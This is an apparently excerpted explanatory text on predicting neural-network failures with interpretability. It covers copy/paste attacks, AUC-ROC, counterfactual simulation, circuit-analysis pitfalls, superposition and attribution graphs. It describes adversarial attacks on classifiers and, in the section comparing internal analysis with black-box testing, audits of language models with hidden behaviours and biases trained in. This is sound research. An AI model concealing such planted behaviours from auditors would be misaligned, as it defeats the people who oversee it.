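Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search and measured how often it succeeds. For each pair of categories, their program made artificial patches and searched about 265,000 natural images for ones that produced similar activations in the network. It excluded images that the network already associated with the target category, then tested the 300 closest matches and kept the ten that worked best. It found, for example, that pasting a cat onto an envelope tends to make the network label the envelope as a carton.

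The table shows how many of the selected images caused the intended error at least half the time.

| Pasted image | Categories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural image chosen by the program | Often confused by the network | 6.9% of 50,000 |
| Piece of a picture from the target category | Often confused by the network | 10.4% |
| Natural image chosen by the program | Clothing and traffic objects | 0.1% of 1,000 |

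For categories that the network often confuses, an unrelated object was about two thirds as effective as a piece of the target. The researchers chose clothing and traffic objects because a car's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian. Only one natural image in 1,000 worked reliably for these categories, although the artificial patches usually worked. Either natural images seldom contain a cue strong enough to make the network confuse such different categories, or the program failed to find the ones that do.

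## Scoring predictions of failure on unseen inputs

Researchers can't learn much about how well a method predicts failure from a few selected successes, like the six attacks that Casper and colleagues first published. To measure that, they need to fix the rules in advance and compare the method with others.

### Rules for a fair test

Suppose an investigator has concluded from a model's circuit that it looks only one column ahead when it adds. A fair test would go as follows:

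1. Before running the model, write down which sums it will get wrong and, if possible, the exact wrong answers.
2. Run the model on fresh sums that played no part in the analysis.
3. Compare the predictions with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives its answer.
4. Compare them also with a *black-box* search, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs. This search should get as much computing power and labour as the internal analysis took.

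For addition, it is hard to predict failures better with internal analysis than with random testing. Someone who ran 10,000 random sums and sorted the errors by digit would soon notice that they cluster where a column adds up to 9. The internal analysis would have to predict failures that random testing misses, such as those on inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

### Measuring predictions with AUC-ROC

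If a model is right 99% of the time, someone who always predicts success is 99% accurate but finds no failures. Researchers therefore often use *AUC-ROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half.

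Suppose a method gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC-ROC of 1, and random scores give an AUC-ROC of 0.5 on average.

A detector with a good AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a model gives 9,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Its AUC-ROC is 0.85, but only 80 of its 1,070 flags, about 7%, are on wrong answers.

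AUC-ROC also doesn't account for when an alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a rule based on the response length cap scored 0.999 at telling one model's failed responses from the rest, but it never gave an early alarm. A probe with almost the same AUC-ROC gave early alarms for about 80% of failures. Even random alarms scored 0.89.

A weak baseline can make any method of predicting failure look good. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that a small external program predicted whether a model's responses were correct with an AUC-ROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the confidence the model expressed in words. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to every question, although its preference for "yes" was stronger when "yes" was right. A probe easily beats those answers, but the strength of the preference, which anyone can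 read from the output probabilities, separated correct answers from incorrect ones 75% as well as the best probe did. In a larger model, the two performed indistinguishably.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues tested whether a known mechanism helps predict errors on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ systematically from those a model was trained or analysed on. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each task's inputs in two ways that should not affect the answer. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

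| Task | Changes to the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears only once in a passage | Chinese names; reworded prompt | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Name a city's country | Another language; different examples in the prompt | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B"; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65% | 60%; 55% |
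| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passage; reworded prompt | 97% | 96%; 92% |

Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model still uses its usual mechanism on a new input. For the task with names, it works like this:

1. Using familiar passages that the model gets right, find where it stores whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues did this with interchange interventions.
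2. Run the model on a new passage. Suppose this introduces Mary and John, and the model answers "Mary". If it used its usual mechanism, it must have stored "first".
3. Take a familiar passage about Anna and Tom, where the right answer is Tom, and overwrite the stored value with the one from the new passage. The model should now answer "Anna".
4. Repeat this with other familiar passages. The score is the share of answers that come out as expected.

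A low score suggests that the model either stored no clear value for the new passage or reached its answer another way, so the answer is less trustworthy. The method needs no examples of wrong answers. But when the expected result comes from the model's own answer, as in step 2, a model that clearly stored the wrong value could still score high.

*Value probing* takes less compute because it needs no repeated runs. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on familiar inputs to tell the stored values apart, here "first" and "second". For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. The score is 0.97 if the classifier gives "first" a 97% probability, and close to 0.5 if it rates the two values about equally likely.

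They compared these methods with the model's confidence and with a probe that read the activations at the last token of the prompt and was trained on labelled right and wrong answers. None of the methods saw labelled examples of the changed inputs. Half of the answers in each test were wrong. The table gives the AUC-ROC for six of the ten changes. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions of the score.

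| Change | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cities, another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Extra exam option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

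Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Familiar inputs are a poor test of these methods. The probe, for example, beat counterfactual simulation on prices in dollars, scoring 0.96, but fell to 0.63 when the currency changed.

Choosing the best version of the confidence score after seeing the results overstates how well it predicts failure. On the longer Harry Potter passages, confidence in the answer itself scored 0.93, but it scored only 0.49 on the reworded prompts, where confidence in the first few tokens did better. In another test, the examples in the prompt all came from one country. As the model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnamese cities to 72% with Surinamese ones, the best confidence score dropped from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

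The method did worst on the exam questions and the Harry Potter task, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism. It did worse than confidence on the longer Harry Potter passages, and its small lead on the reworded ones was within the margin of error. On ordinary exam questions it scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for confidence. Huang and colleagues point out that questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format.

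Someone therefore has to identify a mechanism before the method can predict anything. Even a mechanism that passes interchange interventions may be a poor predictor, because the model performs some early steps equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong. The method also applies only to inputs already in hand. It does not help people find new inputs to try, whereas the bracket-counting circuit did. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability should also help find new inputs, by producing hard tests tailored to each model.

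Huang and colleagues did not compare counterfactual simulation with a black-box method that uses as many model runs. Counterfactual simulation reruns the model many times for each prediction, and the same number of runs could be used to repeat the original question and check whether the answers agree. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model by asking each factual question five times and withholding the answer when the five responses disagreed. This cut confident errors from 57.3% to 4.9%, but the model then answered only 28.2% of the questions. Because the model and task differed from those Huang and colleagues used, it is still unknown which method predicts failure better.

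### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted the behaviour of whole models rather than single answers. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by either counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The unseen strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but were badly nested, so the two rules gave different answers on all of them.

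All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On unseen strings, some followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 models accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the badly formed ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

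To predict which rule each model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads on familiar strings. In some models, a head distinguished the positions by which closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Any such position proves that a string is badly nested. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unseen strings, as the nesting rule requires, and 68% of those that rejected most of the unseen strings had such a head.

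They then tried to predict the rule for models left out of the analysis, comparing three sources of information. The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay.

| Information used | AUC-ROC, random new models | AUC-ROC, new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
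| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the new models shared their settings with models already tested, those settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the network. When the combination of settings was untried, the settings predicted the rule little better than chance, and only the network's internal patterns were useful for predicting it.

The patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues ablated them by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with the other type followed it more, so those heads had been reducing use of the rule they predicted. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions, and a similar pattern predicted the rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, but ablating it changed almost nothing.

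A pattern can predict how models will do on unseen inputs without causing the result, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm. Such a pattern can help someone choose between models trained in similar ways, but it doesn't help them repair the models or decide which new inputs to try. Strengthening the second type of nesting head, for example, would probably make the models worse. The pattern may also stop being predictive when training changes.

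This fits with Huang and colleagues' finding that features a model actually uses are more reliable predictors than features that merely accompany right answers. They predicted individual answers after the inputs had changed, and the features that merely accompanied right answers often stopped being predictive. Li and colleagues compared many models on one kind of unseen input, and even then the prediction weakened for models trained with unfamiliar settings.

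Two other studies also used models' internals to predict how well they would generalize. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how image classifiers arrange pictures of the same class internally. These measures were better than ordinary test accuracy at predicting how well a classifier's features would transfer to new classes. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) scored 48 classifiers by whether each class's circuit stayed the same across picture styles and differed from the circuits of other classes. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on activations.

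Circuits can also help predict individual errors when nobody knows what the circuits compute. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 language models that did well on sums in digits (median accuracy 87.4%) but badly on the same sums in English words (36.4%) or Italian words (6.8%). They located the neurons that mattered most for sums in digits and measured how much a model relied on them for each sum in words. Models almost always got a sum wrong when they hardly used these neurons, but using them didn't guarantee a right answer, so failure was easier to predict than success.

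In one of these models, de Varda and colleagues compared this measure with *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In English, the circuit measure accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness, and entropy accounted for 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% for the circuit measure and 20.4% for entropy. The circuit measure added some information that entropy did not provide, but entropy is much easier to compute.

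### Internal analysis against black-box testing

Few studies have directly compared how well internal analysis and black-box testing find failures. The closest ones from 2026 mostly use models with planted rules or biases so that researchers can check the answers, but these planted flaws may not represent failures that arise naturally.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted 90 others. Some agents also received the model's own explanations or the output of an interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The table shows how many predictions were right, depending on how the researchers had trained the models to explain themselves.

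| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program that assumes the right type of rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, helped by about four to six percentage points. Circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the other tools mainly detected which facts were in the input rather than which the model used to decide.

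The last row of the table is a reason for caution even about relevance patching, the successful tool. A simple program listed decision rules that fitted the ten cases and took a vote among them. It almost matched relevance patching when explanations were misleading, without access to the models' internals. All the agents also had to work with ten random cases, and an investigator who could choose the cases, as with contrasting inputs, might need the internal tool less.

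In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. A black-box experiment was enough to find that the names had misled the model.

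Karvonen and colleagues then asked AI agents to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Agents given any of three tools that describe a model's activations predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. The tools sometimes provided useful information but at other times misled the agent. The researchers excluded activation patching because an agent could use it to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't cover the methods researchers use to trace circuits.

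In *AuditBench* (2026), agents searched for hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models. Tools that used activations did worse than the best black-box tools, although they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that such tools helped agents find planted racial biases, but one made age biases harder to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, acknowledges that black-box methods perform well but argues that they don't show which part of a model caused a failure or how to fix it.

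In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers hid flaws in medical prediction models and asked GPT-6 Astra to find them from the models' outputs alone. They gave it access to internal weights for only two networks, neither of which had a planted flaw, so the study cannot show whether that access helps find flaws.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition announced in July 2026, comes closer to a fair test. Entrants predict whether a model that solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still solve it after changes such as new numbers. The organisers keep 30 test problems secret and run every entry on their own servers. In their trials on one model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its written reasoning was right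 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

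## How internal analysis reaches the wrong verdict

Investigators can also fail to predict a model's errors because they misunderstand its mechanism. Ethologists drew false conclusions by testing a single *Sphex* wasp or by showing gull chicks one dummy more often than the others, and the methods for examining networks have comparable weaknesses. Some methods can make a general algorithm look like a heuristic, and others can do the opposite. Even a correct account of the mechanism may not predict an attack, because some attacks seem to work without exploiting any heuristic.

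### Circuits that fit only the prompts used to find them

Researchers usually look for a circuit using similar prompts that the model answers correctly. This approach can miss parts that matter only for other prompts, as happened with GPT-2's circuit for repeated names. It can also pick out parts that give the model no information about the question.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found twelve neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, chose the right capital from two cities labelled A and B. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right letter by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions, and on ten new questions the preference fell by 24%. But when Yavuz set the neurons to the activity they had shown on other capital questions, the preference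 hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal the model needed. There was no sign that it had removed information about any particular capital.

An experimenter can catch this error by both setting a part's activity to zero and replacing it with the part's activity on another input of the same kind. If only setting it to zero has an effect, the part probably does not help the model tell those inputs apart.

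The method of scoring a circuit can hide errors too. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a circuit's parts when scoring it, even connections that the circuit leaves out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits for copying a sequence of tokens by up to 85 percentage points.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which then compute under conditions that do not occur in the intact model. As a result, a faithfulness score can be higher for the circuit that does worse on held-out prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found such scores highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices. A circuit is more convincing if it scores well under several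 methods and also reproduces the model's individual answers, including the wrong ones.

### Simplified versions that part from the model

To understand what part of a model computes, researchers often study a simplified version of it, for instance one that keeps only the few directions along which the part's activity varies most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still agrees with the original on unfamiliar inputs.

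Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer's attention head uses the nesting depth at each position to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers reduced the representations that determine where this head attends to four dimensions. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions often differed from those of the original, which was still almost perfect.

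The simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original network needed for harder strings. Someone who studied only the simplified versions might conclude that the original network relied on a heuristic about odd and even depths.

A different simplification caused the opposite error. The researchers made the head attend only to its top-ranked position. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. It would therefore make the network's method look more general than it is.

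Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. One attention head appeared to help the model repeat earlier words by finding a previous occurrence and copying what came next. The researchers simplified this head and checked cases where the original model had correctly predicted a repeated word. The simplified model made the same prediction in 75% of these cases on Java, but in as few as 61% on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no such gap, so testing one kind of unfamiliar input can miss failures on another.

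One remedy is to include unfamiliar inputs when choosing which directions to keep, but this may not be enough, because a feature can be essential for rare inputs and still account for little of the overall variation. Researchers therefore have to test the simplified model on the same unfamiliar inputs as the original. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether the failures they predicted from their bracket-counting circuit also occurred in the complete model.

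### Parts that take over when another is removed

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant if other parts compensate for its loss. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the right answer's score and head B adds 1, but B adds 3 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the total only from 4 to 3, so A seems no more important than B. Removing both lowers it to 0.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer compensated by having a larger effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency across several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so an ablation would make the head look harmful.

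Rushing and Nanda identified two ways a model can compensate for a missing attention head without having a spare copy of it. A rescaling step just before the output can enlarge the remaining signals when one is missing. Also, some neurons normally cancel part of the head's signal and stop doing so when it disappears.

If removing a suspected heuristic changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. Removing suspected parts together as well as separately is a better test, but testing every combination is practical only for small groups. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each twelve-neuron group.

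The questions in that experiment required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz copied in the neurons' activity from the simpler question of which country the tower is in, and this often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". The table shows how many questions had their answer changed like this, and how many of those had two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that could each cause the change alone.

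| Model | Questions | Changed by the full group | Changed by either of two separate subsets | Fewest neurons needed for a question about *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Altering twelve random neurons never changed the preferred answer. But copying activity from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the preference for the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption. Still, the result shows that being able to change an answer does not make a small group of neurons *the* group responsible for it.

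### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The same problem applies to whole algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

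This network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that computed the function perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations. They also searched the network for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, at 159 different sets of locations in all.

As layer size grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but usually still left more than one.

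This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, so every algorithm that computes it correctly is general on that domain. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts and controls the network's behaviour. The ambiguity becomes a problem when one explanation is a heuristic, another is a general algorithm, and the tests include only inputs on which they agree.

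*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a small example to show how a further intervention can rule out explanations that fit all the ordinary answers. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A alone explains all the ordinary answers, and so does B alone. Preferring the smaller explanation does not help, because they are the same size. But if an experimenter forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which B alone cannot explain. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so the correct explanation includes both parts.

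Two circuits can also have different connections without representing different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Each circuit worked about as well on the other tokens, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained small transformers that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

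### When the search can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions depend on a *map*, which specifies where and how a network stores each variable of an algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which represent variables as directions in the network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task if the map can take any form.

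Two of the assumptions explain why. First, the activations must still identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate any variable from them. Second, each possible output must have a pattern of activations that produces it, so the map can select the pattern that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can then perform the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

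The researchers also showed that this can happen in practice. For the task of choosing the right name in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store", they looked for a variable that records the order of the names. With flexible maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

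*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the theorem but argues that not every such map provides a good explanation. In its example, a child sees two pairs of pictures of faces and says whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the faces within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A good explanation should predict success on such new inputs, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect it.

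Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A flexible map failed when they tested it on names not used in the search. But they also point out that linear maps can sometimes score higher than the network itself, so restricting the map does not guarantee that the network, rather than the map, performs the computation. Linear maps could also miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly.

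Makelov and colleagues raised a related concern that swapping activity along chosen directions might activate pathways the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive explanations would count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches.

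The replies are convincing only for explanations that have passed a test on new inputs. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check, because a similar score would mean that the score could come from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

### When a finding holds for another model

A correct explanation of one model may not apply to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five properties of a model's parts that might carry over: what a part does, when it develops in training, where it is in the model, how it interacts with other parts, and which region of the space of possible weights it occupies.

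Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The study covered four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine copies of each size trained from different random weights. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions varied much more, so someone who found such a head in one copy could expect to find one in another but would have to search for it again. The study measured which tokens the heads attended to, which does not establish what the heads contribute to the output.

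A verdict on one model is most likely to hold for another when the operation is simple and widely useful. Li and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data was enough to give models different mechanisms for tracking shuffled objects. The number of neurons Yavuz found for the same question about *The Lion King* also varied between models, from four to eight. A verdict on one model is therefore a hypothesis about another, and contrasting inputs are usually the quickest way to test it.

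### Attacks that need no heuristic

Even if an investigator avoids all these errors and correctly finds that a model uses a general algorithm, an adversary might fool the model by corrupting the information the algorithm receives. For example, if a network compares two numbers in a photograph, slight changes to the pixels could make it read 42 as 92. It would then judge that number to be larger than 47, even though its comparison algorithm works correctly.

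One proposed cause of such misreadings is *superposition*. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature of an input, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most inputs, so the network can represent many more than 100 if their directions overlap slightly.

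The cost is interference. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ, it adds a false signal to feature j of

aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions. The product in brackets is 0 for directions at right angles and grows as they overlap. Networks can learn a threshold that suppresses small false signals. Suppose that the threshold for "dog" is 0.5 and that 400 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. An ordinary picture with three of those features at strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.3, which the threshold removes. An adversary who raises all 400 by just 0.02 produces 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8, and the network detects a dog.

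Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks and increased superposition by making the features rarer. For each input, they then searched for the most damaging change no larger than 10% of an average input's size. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. For a second type of attack, calculated from the networks' weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

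They also ran the experiment in the other direction. Training the networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced their superposition.

The toy networks provide good evidence that an attack can work without a misleading cue, because their only task was to reproduce the features, so there was no separate label for a cue to predict. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which complicates the result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks harder to attack, so it would hide the effect rather than create it.

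The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can count its features exactly. Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. These worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A strong attack on the images raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

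### Fragile features as a rival explanation

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial inputs exploit features that predict the right label but are easy to alter. If so, these attacks exploit heuristics, because the model uses the fragile feature as a cue and the adversary supplies that cue without the object that normally accompanies it.

Gorton and Lewis offer another interpretation of the classifiers that learned from attacked images alone. Those images were labeled with the false class the attack targeted, but the attack may have activated a mixture of individually useful, interfering features, and a classifier could learn something from that mixture.

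The ResNet18 results fit both views. Training against attacks might reduce superposition directly, or it might make the network discard fragile features, which would reduce superposition as a side effect because fewer features would be left to represent. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were harder to fool when fragile features had been removed from their training images, but this finding is ambiguous for the same reason.

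A decisive experiment would give a network enough room to represent every feature separately without changing the training data. The network should become much more robust if superposition is the main cause of its vulnerability, but remain vulnerable if fragile features are the main cause, because those features would still predict the labels. Both causes could contribute, and Gorton and Lewis do not claim to have ruled out others.

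### Fooling neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Biological vision is the usual example of a system that small changes to an image cannot fool. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this on neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognise objects. They recorded from 21 sites while the monkey looked at pictures. Since they could not read the brain's connections, they trained an artificial network to predict the neurons' responses, used it to design small changes to the pictures that would alter those responses, and improved it with each day's recordings.

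The sites were about a tenth as sensitive to these changes as the corresponding units in a standard image classifier, but slightly more sensitive than units in classifiers trained to resist attacks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers designed the attacks with an imperfect model of the brain.

With somewhat larger changes to the pictures, Guo and colleagues could make a site respond more strongly to a picture from its least preferred category (310 spikes per second on average) than to ordinary pictures from its favourite one (216). These altered pictures, which they call "super-stimuli", usually still looked nothing like the favourite category.

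The experiment measured the responses of small groups of neurons, not whether the monkey misidentified the pictures. Each attack targeted one site, whereas recognising an object uses many. The finding is therefore weak evidence that monkeys are easy to fool. But it shows that one part of a visual system can be vulnerable even when the whole system recognises objects reliably, so a successful attack on one part of a network does not prove that the whole network relies on a heuristic.

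### What a general algorithm guarantees under attack

A verdict of "general algorithm" means that an adversary can't fool the model with valid inputs on which a cue misleads. For example, if a model compares typed two-digit numbers correctly by a general algorithm, choosing 47 and 42 instead of 47 and 12 won't help an adversary. This holds only if the algorithm controls the final answer. In Leela, later layers sometimes overrode the look-ahead.

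The guarantee covers only the stated domain. If the numbers appear in photographs, an analysis of the comparison step doesn't show how reliably the network reads the pixels. Typed input gives an adversary less freedom, because they can't change a token by 2%. However, they may be able to add other text to the prompt, which takes the input outside the domain the investigator analysed.

When an attack succeeds, the model's intermediate variables can help locate the fault. If the network stored 92 for a picture of 42 and then compared 92 with 47 correctly, the reading step failed. If it stored both numbers correctly but chose the smaller one, the fault lies in the comparison or a later step.

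The form of an attack also helps identify its cause. Changes that exploit interference between features tend to look like noise, and nobody could describe them as a strategy. The ring attack on KataGo, however, consists of legal moves that a person can learn and repeat. This suggests a flaw in how the program evaluates rings, although interference could still contribute to that flaw.

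## Large models: written reasoning, self-reports and refusals

Most of the circuits described so far come from small networks, or from models that had to answer in a single step. Deployed models are much larger and can write out their reasoning, use calculators and other tools, explain their answers when asked, and refuse requests. Any of these abilities can rely on undetected heuristics.

### Attribution graphs

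Weight-sparse models cost too much to build at the scale of the most capable models. An alternative is to trace an approximation of a model that is already in use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because many neurons in such a model respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million *features*. These are artificial neurons that often respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas, and few of them are active at once. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the model with its MLPs replaced by the transcoder a *replacement model*.

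An *attribution graph* shows how the replacement model reaches its answer to one prompt. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Add an *error node* wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model's activity, to make up the difference. Copy the original model's attention patterns and treat them as fixed.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features, and the answer, up or down.
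4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence, then group related features by hand under a label.

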